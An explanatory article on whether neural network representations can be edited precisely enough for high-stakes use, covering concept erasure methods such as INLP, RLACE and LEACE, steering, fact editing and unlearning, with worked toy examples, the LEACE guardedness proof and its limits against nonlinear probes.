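# Can a neural network's learned representations be edited precisely enough for high-stakes use?

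## What editing a representation means and why high stakes matter

Representation editing means altering the numbers a trained neural network computes, or the stored numbers it uses to compute them, to try to change one thing about its behaviour. The target might be a link between women and nursing, an out-of-date fact, or some knowledge of how to grow a pathogen. The field is young, but *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 130 papers to survey one branch of it. Interest has grown as companies put language models into work where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or the right treatment, which is where the precision of an edit matters most.

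### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its *weights*, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists the layers output are called *activations*, which vary with the input. A *representation* is the list that one layer produces for one input, and later layers use it to compute their own outputs.

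Suppose a network scores résumés, and one of its layers produces just two numbers (a layer in a large language model would produce thousands). Men's résumés average (3, 5) at this layer and women's average (5, 3). The second number minus the first represents gender, and it is +2 for the average man and −2 for the average woman. The sum is 8 for both, and in this example it tracks years of experience. So gender varies along one *direction*, the vector (−1, 1), and experience along another, (1, 1). A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from representations. Here a probe could read gender by checking whether the second number is bigger than the first. An edit could replace both numbers with their average, which turns both (3, 5) and (5, 3) into (4, 4). A later layer that adds the two numbers would still get 8, but subtracting them would now give zero.

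The *linear representation hypothesis* claims that real networks resemble this toy example in representing high-level concepts as directions that one can add and scale. In the best-known illustration, adding a male-to-female vector to the word vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the standard design for language models, but accepts that directions approximate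 some concepts well over a useful range.

The weak version is harder to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes were 62–75% accurate at classifying stones as black or white, but accuracy reached 99% when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone". An engineer who looked for a black/white direction to edit would have targeted the wrong concept.

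Even when a good probe can read a concept from a representation, the model may never use that concept. If no later layer in the toy model subtracts the two numbers, a probe can still find gender, but removing it changes no score.

The other gap is geometric. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the direction a probe reads along and the direction an edit pushes along are different mathematical objects, although software stores both as plain lists of numbers. In the original toy network, the probe and the step from women to men both pointed along (−1, 1). Suppose a second copy of the network doubles the first number and halves the weights applied to it afterwards, so that every résumé gets the same score as before. Men now average (6, 5) and women (10, 3), so the step from women to men is (−4, 2). But the probe that gives the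 same answers as before now weights the numbers by (−½, 1), which is a different direction. A vector that reads a concept well may therefore be the wrong one to push along.

### Four kinds of edit

*Concept erasure* transforms representations so that a class of probes can no longer predict a concept from them. The engineer works out the transformation in advance from labelled examples, then applies it to the activations whenever the model runs. Averaging the two numbers in the toy is a simple case. The usual target is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely known erasure method, justifies this kind of target by arguing that if no probe in a class can beat a constant guess, the model can't use the concept either. That argument depends on the class being expressive enough relative to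 the model.

*Steering* changes a model's activations along a direction while the model runs, without changing its weights. Wehner and colleagues describe finding a direction for honesty by giving the model instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, recording the activations, and taking the difference. An operator can then add that vector to the activations on new inputs, adjust its strength, and switch it off for the next request. Other versions of steering remove the component along the direction or hold it at a fixed value, which is close to erasure.

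*Fact editing*, also called knowledge editing or model editing in the literature, makes a one-time change to a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. An engineer might use it after an election to replace the name a model gives for the president of Mexico. Several leading methods first locate the layers that seem to store the fact, then change only those layers. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested batches of up to 10,000 facts.

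*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer has a body of knowledge, such as one person's records, a copyrighted book or the technical steps for making a weapon. When the target is a known set of training documents, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define the exact ideal as a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without those documents. Most practical methods approximate this by training the model a little further to raise its error on the material to forget while keeping its error low on the material to retain. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, criticize the word's current use for both removing the influence of data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. Suppression, such as having the model decline to answer, may leave the information in the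 model.

### What makes an edit surgical

*LEACE* uses "surgical" narrowly to mean the smallest change to the representations that achieves erasure. High-stakes use needs a broader definition, in which a *surgical edit* achieves its target, covers every relevant input, leaves everything else unchanged and lasts.

For fact editing, *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates three of these requirements with an edit about Mexico's leader. After the edit, the model should name Claudia Sheinbaum when asked the edited question (reliability) and when the question is reworded as "Who currently leads Mexico?" (generality). It should still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France (locality). This customary set of three omits persistence, but Xu and colleagues include it among their six tests for unlearning, along with resistance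 to deliberate recovery attempts and coverage of every place the information might survive. In a deployed system, those places can include a search index or an assistant's memory as well as the model.

Editing one concept without changing anything else is harder than the question about Paris suggests, because concepts are correlated in the data. In the résumé network, suppose the men in the engineer's sample happen to have more experience, so that they average (4, 6) while the women still average (5, 3). The vector between the averages is then (−1, 3), which mixes gender and experience. The engineer removes all variation along this vector by moving every representation to the level of the midpoint between the groups. A man at (4, 6) goes to (4.5, 4.5) and a woman at (6, 4) goes to (5.7, 4.9). Their coordinates both summed to 10 before the edit, meaning equal experience, but now sum to 9 and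 10.6. The edit has closed the gap between the group averages but created one between two equally experienced people. A test on unrelated questions would miss this kind of *side effect*.

An edit can also meet the first three requirements on the day an engineer makes it and fail the fourth a week later. Suppose the model answers all the questions above correctly after the Mexico edit. The company then fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, training it further on a narrower dataset, and the model names the old president again. Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of loss. They made 1,000 edits to the model Llama 2 using the AlphaEdit method, and 93.23% of them succeeded. They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense reasoning questions, using a technique that saves compute by training small add-on matrices, and the success rate fell to 50.45%.

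Compression can also undo an edit. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that existing unlearning methods change each weight by 47 to 828 times less than the rounding step in a common 4-bit format, so rounding can erase the change. Fine-tuning and compression are routine before deployment, so an engineer who tests only the freshly edited model may be testing a different model from the one customers use.

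### The argument from high stakes

The case for editing assumes that models hold information that should not affect the decision at hand. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) gives a disturbing example from medicine. The study trained a probe to predict race from hospital discharge summaries, using features from a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. The most predictive feature responded to mentions of African-American ethnicity, but also to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

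Whether such information affects decisions is less settled. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations and found that models systematically favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The study linked this pattern to shifts in the models' internal representations. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender in any model it tested. Differences in the models and hiring tasks could easily explain the conflicting results. The safest version of the premise is that the information is often present and some models use it on some tasks.

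Whether a model should use a concept also depends on the decision. A patient's sex is irrelevant to whether she is telling the truth about her pain but highly relevant to many diagnoses. Deleting the concept from a medical model altogether would be a mistake, so the engineer has to edit only a particular use of it.

Instructions and output checks may not stop a model from using race or gender in its decisions. Telling a model to ignore them is easy, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions failed once hiring tests included realistic detail. An output filter can catch a slur or a recipe for nerve gas because the harmful content is in the text, but a rejected application looks the same whatever caused the rejection. Bias shows up only when somebody compares many decisions. Hiding names from the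 model is not enough either, since a college or a turn of phrase can reveal the same information.

The remaining premise is that retraining is slow and costly. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning, but that it is often too expensive for today's largest models. Thousands of people might each ask a company to delete their data, and in principle each request would require another run, though the company could handle requests in batches. Retraining also works only for items that someone can find and remove from the dataset. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man may still draw something very like him. Gender is even harder to remove, because hardly any large body of text is free of it.

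If all three premises hold, a direct edit is attractive because it is quick, takes little compute, and targets the fault itself. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an undated write-up of experiments on removing concepts from image classifiers, concludes that the need for surgical editing grows with the stakes. That is plausible, but a greater need for such editing is not evidence that it works. Wehner and colleagues, who are broadly optimistic, still list reliability and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among the things that must improve before practical use.

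The counterargument is that high stakes also make an edit that only appears to work more harmful. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method that set each neutral word's component along a "he minus she" direction to zero. They also used that component to measure bias, so by their measure the bias was gone. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, then took the 5,000 words that had been most gendered before the edit and trained a non-linear classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of them. The classifier correctly predicted the gender of the other 4,000 words 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% on the original vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could still favour men through such neighbours while being formally "oblivious" to gender.

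A false success of this kind can be worse than no edit, because people who believe a bias is gone stop looking for it. Suppose an edit works with probability *p*. If it works, it prevents harm *B*. If it only seems to work, it adds harm *C*, mostly because the people in charge have relaxed their other safeguards. The edit is worth making when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*B*. If false confidence does twice the harm that a working edit prevents, *p* has to exceed two thirds. If the stakes rise tenfold, *B* and *C* both grow by a factor of ten and the threshold doesn't change. On this simple model, higher stakes don't affect whether the edit is worth making, but they do make it more valuable to find out *p*. The deployer also has some control over *C*. For example, a bank that keeps auditing its loan decisions after the edit loses much less if the edit has failed.

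An edit also has to beat the alternatives, all of which have drawbacks. Prompting is the cheapest and the easiest to undo, and it can be combined with an edit. Retraining gives the strongest assurance that specific documents don't influence the model. Filtering the training data gives much the same assurance at lower cost, but the developer has to know before training what to leave out. Declining to deploy the model avoids its errors but returns the decision to people, who also discriminate. Researchers have studied discrimination in hiring for decades by sending employers matched applications.

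The open question is whether anyone can show, for a particular edit in a particular model, that *p* is high enough. Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence where it applies, because it covers every input that meets its assumptions, but a deployed network may not meet them. When researchers choose a network's concepts themselves, they can check cleanly what an edit removed, but the network is less realistic. Benchmarks compare rival methods on the same questions, but can miss whatever those questions leave out. Persistence tests check whether an edit lasts after the engineer has finished, and trials on hiring, lending and clinical tasks come closest to the decisions people worry about. Developers' records of use can show whether firms trust edits enough to rely on them, and regulators' rules determine how much proof a firm would have to produce.

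## The proof behind erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure has the strongest mathematical guarantee of any kind of edit. *LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, shows how to compute an edit from labelled representations and proves that it achieves linear guardedness. It also proves that no other edit of the same simple form can achieve this while changing the representations less. Two earlier methods had the same goal, and their shortcomings show why these proofs were needed.

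### Two earlier methods

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). The engineer trains a linear probe to predict a concept with two groups, such as male and female. The probe's score depends on a single direction, so the engineer removes each representation's component along that direction, and the probe then gives every representation the same score. The engineer repeats this with a new probe trained on what is left, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the larger group.

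The 2020 paper tested this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning of the 150,000 most common words. A linear classifier separated the two sets with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions picked by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. So gender was spread over more of the space than the obvious word pairs captured.

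Each round deletes a dimension, though, and INLP can need many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes in sequence to remove gender from the representations of short biographies produced by BERT, a 2018 language model. Accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

A small example shows why one round isn't enough. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂, for each person in two groups of equal size. One group averages (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), so only x₁ differs between them on average. Across everyone, each number has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

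A least-squares probe for the group has weights proportional to (2, −1). The weight on x₂ is negative, even though x₂ has the same average in both groups, because subtracting some of x₂ cancels part of the noise in x₁. Removing the representations' component along (2, −1) moves the group averages to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so a second probe can still separate the groups. A second round then sets both numbers to zero for everyone, which removes all other information along with the group. This happens because the probe uses a different direction from the one in which the groups differ, a mismatch that Yao, Li and Liu described.

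In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) replaced the repeated rounds with RLACE, which pits a projection that removes a fixed number of directions against a linear classifier. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the classifier to lower its error and adjusting the projection to raise that error. Searching over projections is awkward because the average of two projections usually isn't a projection, so RLACE lets the search pass through such averages.

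For a least-squares probe, the contest has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction of covariance between the representation and the concept. In the example that direction is (1, 0), so (x₁, x₂) becomes (0, x₂). For ordinary classifiers, the 2022 paper had to rely on the search, which worked well. By removing a single direction from BERT's representations, RLACE cut accuracy at predicting gender from 99.32% to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% that comes from always guessing the larger group. INLP removed 100 directions to reach 53.21%, and it lowered accuracy at predicting profession from 79.14% to 71.94%, while RLACE lowered it to 78.86%.

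*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the vector between the two group averages, and this blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The paper attributed most of INLP's further effects to the loss of dimensions. The theorem in *LEACE* explains why only the averages matter.

### When no linear probe can beat a constant guess

A linear probe computes b + Ax, where x is the representation. Training chooses the weights A and the constants b to minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Most common losses are *convex*, which means that the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression are both convex.

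*LEACE* defines representations as *linearly guarding* a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This broadens the definition in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), which used cross-entropy and allowed a small amount of information to remain.

The theorem is that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation. This is equivalent to every number in the representation having zero covariance with the concept, and also to every linear probe, whatever its purpose, having the same average output for each group.

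One half of the proof rests on Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear probe and consider its loss on women. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is at least what it would be if every woman had the women's mean representation. The same goes for men. If the two means are the same vector μ, the probe's prediction at both is b + Aμ, which is a constant. So

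average loss of the probe ≥ average loss of the constant guess b + Aμ ≥ average loss of the best constant guess.

No linear probe escapes this argument, including those that nobody has thought of training. INLP could only stop when the latest probe failed.

For the other half, suppose the means differ. We can start from the best constant guess and move the weights slightly towards the difference between the means. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is proportional to that difference, so a small enough move lowers the loss, which shows that the constant guess wasn't the best predictor. This connects to covariance because the covariance between xᵢ and membership of a group equals the group's share of the population times the difference between the group's mean xᵢ and the overall mean. The covariance is therefore zero only if those two means are equal.

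The theorem covers only convex losses, which leaves out accuracy. Say a representation is a single number. In group A, a quarter of people are at −3 and the rest at +1. In group B, a quarter are at +3 and the rest at −1. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy will give the number no weight. But assigning positive numbers to group A and negative numbers to group B classifies 75% of people correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ranking in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their means are equal. The 2020 definition of guardedness, which used accuracy, was stricter in this respect than the one in the theorem.

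The equal-means condition is also demanding because it applies to every number in the representation, including those that track something else, such as experience in the résumé network.

### The smallest change that works

Suppose the edit multiplies each representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector. The new covariance with the concept is then P times the old one, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when that product is zero. Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix. LEACE, short for *least-squares concept erasure*, picks the one that gives the smallest mean squared change to the representations.

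LEACE replaces each number in the representation with the combination of the original numbers that is closest to it on average, among those that have no covariance with the concept. In the example, a combination of x₁ and x₂ has the same average in both groups only if it leaves out x₁, so only multiples of x₂ qualify. The best substitute for x₂ is therefore x₂ itself, and the best substitute for x₁ is its regression prediction from x₂. The slope of that regression is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂, or 1/2, so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂).

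The group averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both become (0, 0), as the theorem requires. The second number is unchanged, and the first changes by x₁ − x₂/2, whose mean square is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The plain orthogonal projection to (0, x₂) does worse, changing the first number by x₁, whose mean square is 2, because it discards the part of x₁ that could be recovered from x₂.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Group averages afterwards | Mean squared change |
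|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | both (0, 0) | 4 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | both (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | both (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − 1, x₂) or (x₁ + 1, x₂), by group | both (0, 0) | 1 |

The last row shows a variant for cases where the engineer knows each person's group when applying the edit. It shifts each group's mean to the overall mean and leaves the variation within groups unchanged. Ordinary LEACE needs group labels only to compute the edit, and then works on people whose group is unrecorded.

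For representations of any size, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and W *whitens* the representations, transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two numbers correlate. Q keeps only the part that lies along the whitened covariance with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes only that part.

With two groups this simplifies to

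r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where Σ is the covariance matrix and c is the covariance with the concept, which points from one group mean to the other. In the example c is (1, 0), and the fraction works out as x₁ − x₂/2. The vector Σ⁻¹c is the direction a least-squares probe reads along. LEACE uses it to measure how much to remove, then removes that amount along c. INLP used the probe's direction for both jobs and orthogonal projection used c for both, so each got one of them wrong.

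The edit is "surgical" in this narrow sense of being the smallest. It minimises the mean squared change in ordinary distance and under any other fixed weighting of directions, so an engineer doesn't need to know which directions the later layers are most sensitive to.

The smallest change can still be substantial. In the example, nobody can work out x₁ from (x₂/2, x₂), so LEACE has also destroyed differences in x₁ between people in the same group. The edit is smallest only on average, so it can still be large for a particular person. Someone at (3, −2) ends up at (−1, −2), a squared change of 16.

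### Gender in biographies

*LEACE* first tested the method on the same biographies and task, removing gender from BERT's representations while still predicting professions. Afterward, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. RLACE came close to this result, but LEACE was about 100 times faster because it computes a formula instead of running a search.

Belrose and colleagues also measured gender bias in the profession classifier, which may, for example, recognise a larger share of male surgeons than of female surgeons. Erasure reduced the root mean square of this gap across all professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

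Then they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations. Accuracy recovered a little, to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for men and women overall, but not within a single profession. It is still awkward for anyone who wants to use erasure for fairness, because refitting the last layer is a natural step after an edit, and *Null It Out* recommends it.

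LEACE also works on representations used to search and sort documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied it to German and French summaries of Swiss court cases. The summaries had formed two clusters by language, and LEACE merged them. Across the paper's datasets, LEACE helped most when the unwanted concept lay along the direction in which the documents varied most.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

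Erasing a concept at one layer may not keep it out of the model's later computations, since a later layer might rebuild it from information that a linear probe can't detect. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the inputs to all later layers, so the engineer works from the first layer to the last, computing each edit from the representations produced with the earlier edits in place.

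When Belrose and colleagues tried to remove parts of speech (noun, verb and 16 others) from a single layer of BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on parts of speech. With INLP, the damage to BERT's word predictions peaked at layer 6. With LEACE, the damage was small until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. The INLP result is hard to interpret because deleting hundreds of dimensions would probably hurt any layer.

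The main scrubbing experiment removed part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. Belrose and colleagues computed the edits from about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on another 4 million. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. The table below gives scores in bits per byte of text, where lower means better prediction. It also includes scores for removing random directions, for an orthogonal method called SAL, and for a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

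| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
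| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech, and that LEACE is more surgical than SAL because it does less damage while erasing the same concept. They use "surgical" more loosely here, to mean something like leaving everything else alone, and they support the claim with a comparison, not a proof. The comparison is convincing because LEACE scores better in all seven models.

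The first conclusion needs more care because three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the baseline that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the harm probably came from feeding later layers activations unlike any in training. Erasing random directions is a weak control for this, because a handful out of hundreds or thousands will usually contain little of the variation that the model uses.

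LEACE can lengthen some vectors, and during scrubbing this made the activations at certain layers of some models grow until the model's output was no longer a number. The fix was to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to stop the growth. Any such blend still satisfies the theorem, but it is no longer the smallest possible change.

*LEACE* called for tests on narrower concepts, with checks on whether behaviour changes as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) partly did this in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a small network from scratch on sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew the correct syntactic labels. They then tested it on sentence structures absent from its training data, such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". Here "in the room" describes an indirect object, whereas such phrases had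 described only direct objects in training. Part of the network translated 91.4% of these sentences correctly. Scrubbing information about where phrases begin and end cut its accuracy almost to zero, as expected if it used syntax. Scrubbing the grammatical links between words had the same effect when the task was converting sentences into logical form, but not when it was translation. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applied the procedure to speech recognition, with the speaker's gender as the concept.

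### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee covers only linear ways of reading a representation, but a neural network's later layers apply non-linear functions, and non-linear probes can often recover a concept after linear erasure. Even the last step of a classifier can reveal the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane. One group occupies the top right and bottom left, and the other occupies the remaining two quarters. If the clusters are the same size, the two groups have the same mean. But a classifier with four classes can learn which quarter each point is in, and its answers then reveal each point's group. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier with only two classes can't leak a two-group concept in this way.

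Researchers have built on the theorem. *MANCE* (2026) uses LEACE to equalise the means, then targets the information that non-linear probes could still detect. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the zero-covariance condition from erasure to steering.

The engineer also needs labelled data, and the edit erases whatever the labels record. If an automatic tagger mistakes some verbs for nouns, LEACE equalises the means of the tagger's categories, but the means of the true categories may still differ. Erasing a binary gender label doesn't guarantee that any other aspect of gender is erased. The labels also determine which groups of people must have the same average representation. A version developed by He and colleagues, for example, equalises the means separately among patients with and without a diagnosis.

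The theorem uses the true means and covariances, but an engineer can only estimate them from a sample. The guarantee holds exactly on that sample, but not necessarily on new data. He and colleagues erased attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, then measured how often a linear probe ranked a random photo with the attribute above a random photo without it. On the photos used to compute the edit, the rate was exactly 0.5, the level expected by chance. On new photos, it averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

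He and colleagues also give a rough formula for the size of this leak. If the representation has d numbers, the sample has n people and a fraction q of them have the attribute, a linear probe on new data could reach a score of up to about

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2nq(1 − q)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A real probe would do worse, because whoever trains it has to estimate the leftover direction from limited data too. With 768 numbers and 100,000 people split evenly, the formula gives 0.55, in line with the photographs. With 10,000 people it gives 0.65. If only 5% of those 10,000 have the attribute, it gives 0.82. So the guarantee is weakest for small minorities, who are often the people an edit is meant to protect. An audit on the original sample would miss this, since the probe is certain to score 0.5 there.

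More data reduces this error but doesn't help if the population changes. *Null It Out* warns that its method depends on training data from the same distribution as the data it is later applied to, and that "the burden of verification remains on the user". The same is true of LEACE. A bank that computes the edit from last year's loan applicants has equalised the means for those applicants, and would have to check the means again if it started lending in another region.

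## What concept erasure cannot guarantee

LEACE's guarantee has two limitations that more data can't fix. It doesn't stop nonlinear probes from recovering the erased concept, and it equalises group averages only over the whole population, so differences can remain among people who share a diagnosis or profession. Researchers have found good partial solutions to both problems, but none offers a guarantee as strong as the one against linear probes.

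### Concepts that linear probes miss

After LEACE, the later layers of a model can still recover a concept that a linear probe can't. Suppose one number in a representation is +1 or −1, with equal probability, for everyone in one group, and +3 or −3, with equal probability, for everyone in another. Both groups average zero, so the number has no covariance with the group. LEACE therefore leaves it unchanged, and by the theorem no linear probe can beat a constant guess. But the number's absolute value is 1 throughout the first group and 3 throughout the second, so it separates them perfectly. Later layers can compute that absolute value with two ordinary units, one that passes on positive inputs and one that passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped.

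Real representations leak in the same way. After LEACE, linear probes did only slightly better than chance on new celebrity photographs, but He and colleagues found that a small neural network still ranked a photo with the erased attribute above one without it 86–90% of the time. *MANCE* reports a similar gap for 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After LEACE, a small neural network still detected the concept, on average, about 19 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the larger class. Results varied widely, and linear erasure almost completely removed sycophancy.

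How much the limits of concept erasure matter depends on how the edited representation will be used. If only the rest of one fixed model will use it, an engineer can run that model and check its behavior after the edit. The effects are harder to check when a hospital sends edited representations to other institutions, because the recipients can train any classifier they like on them.

### The most that perfect erasure can keep

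Protection against every possible reader requires the edited representation to be statistically independent of the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what such a representation can retain. Call the original representation X, the concept A and the edited representation Z. The *mutual information* I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X, also in bits, that remains for someone who already knows the concept. Then

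I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

The first step holds because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so A adds no information about Z once X is known. The third step uses the independence of Z and A, which makes I(Z; A) zero. If the eraser keeps u bits of information about X, where u is above the limit H(X | A), it must leak at least u − H(X | A) bits about the concept.

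Under this limit, perfectly erasing a binary gender label need not remove more than one bit of information, because a concept with two groups carries at most one bit. But the paper's derivation assumes a finite set of possible representations, each belonging to only one group, and on some datasets no eraser can reach the limit.

The more serious problem is that the number of bits an edit retains doesn't measure how useful they are. Suppose a résumé representation records only gender and seniority. Half the applicants are women. Three quarters of the women are junior, and three quarters of the men are senior. An edit sends junior women and senior men to output *a*, and senior women and junior men to output *b*. Three quarters of each gender get *a*, so the output reveals nothing about gender. It also retains 0.81 bits, the most that perfect erasure allows here. But half the people with *a*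 are senior, and so are half the people with *b*, so the output also reveals nothing about seniority, which is all the employer wanted to know.

### Training an eraser against nonlinear readers

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to train representations to be close to fully independent of the concept. Their method, Obliviator, uses the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when two variables are independent. It trains a small network to transform the representations so that the new versions depend less on the concept but still depend on the originals. The engineer can also supply task labels to protect, such as professions. After each round, a second step selects the combinations of outputs most closely tied to what the engineer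 wants to keep, and the next round starts from those.

Obliviator erases a concept gradually, so it produces a curve of task accuracy against concept accuracy. Earlier papers mostly reported a single end point. Akbari and colleagues tested it on the biographies used in earlier erasure papers and on two sets of tweets with dialect as a proxy for race. On BERT representations fine-tuned for the task, after the best earlier method was applied, a nonlinear classifier could still predict the concept with accuracy 12 to 14 points above that of always guessing the majority class. Obliviator reduced the classifier's accuracy to about that baseline on all three datasets.

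Erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies made profession much harder to predict. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that when Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to near chance, profession accuracy was only about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used profession labels. Akbari and colleagues found a much smaller loss with representations from DeepSeek, a larger and newer model, when the erasure method used profession labels. They take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects how a particular model encodes gender and profession together, and not necessarily a real-world link between them.

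Akbari and colleagues also found that a failed probe doesn't prove erasure. In one experiment, they tried to erase gender with a deeper network in a single pass, and their neural-network probes then scored at chance. But a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, still predicted gender about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural-network probes matched its accuracy. The information was still there, but in a form that was hard for those probes to learn. They therefore report the best result from ten probes of two kinds. They also checked whether a five-layer network could memorise the gender labels of its own training examples, and found that it increasingly couldn't. That is good evidence of erasure, but they acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

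Simai and colleagues go part of the way towards a guarantee. They train an encoder that turns each representation X into an erased version Z, and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z and the concept label A. Because the decoder is given the label, Z doesn't need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty reduces the dependence between Z and A. If Z and A are independent, the information Z retains about X is H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A). Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so the information retained reaches its upper limit. A representation that achieves both perfect reconstruction and exact independence is therefore secure against every reader and retains as much information as that security allows.

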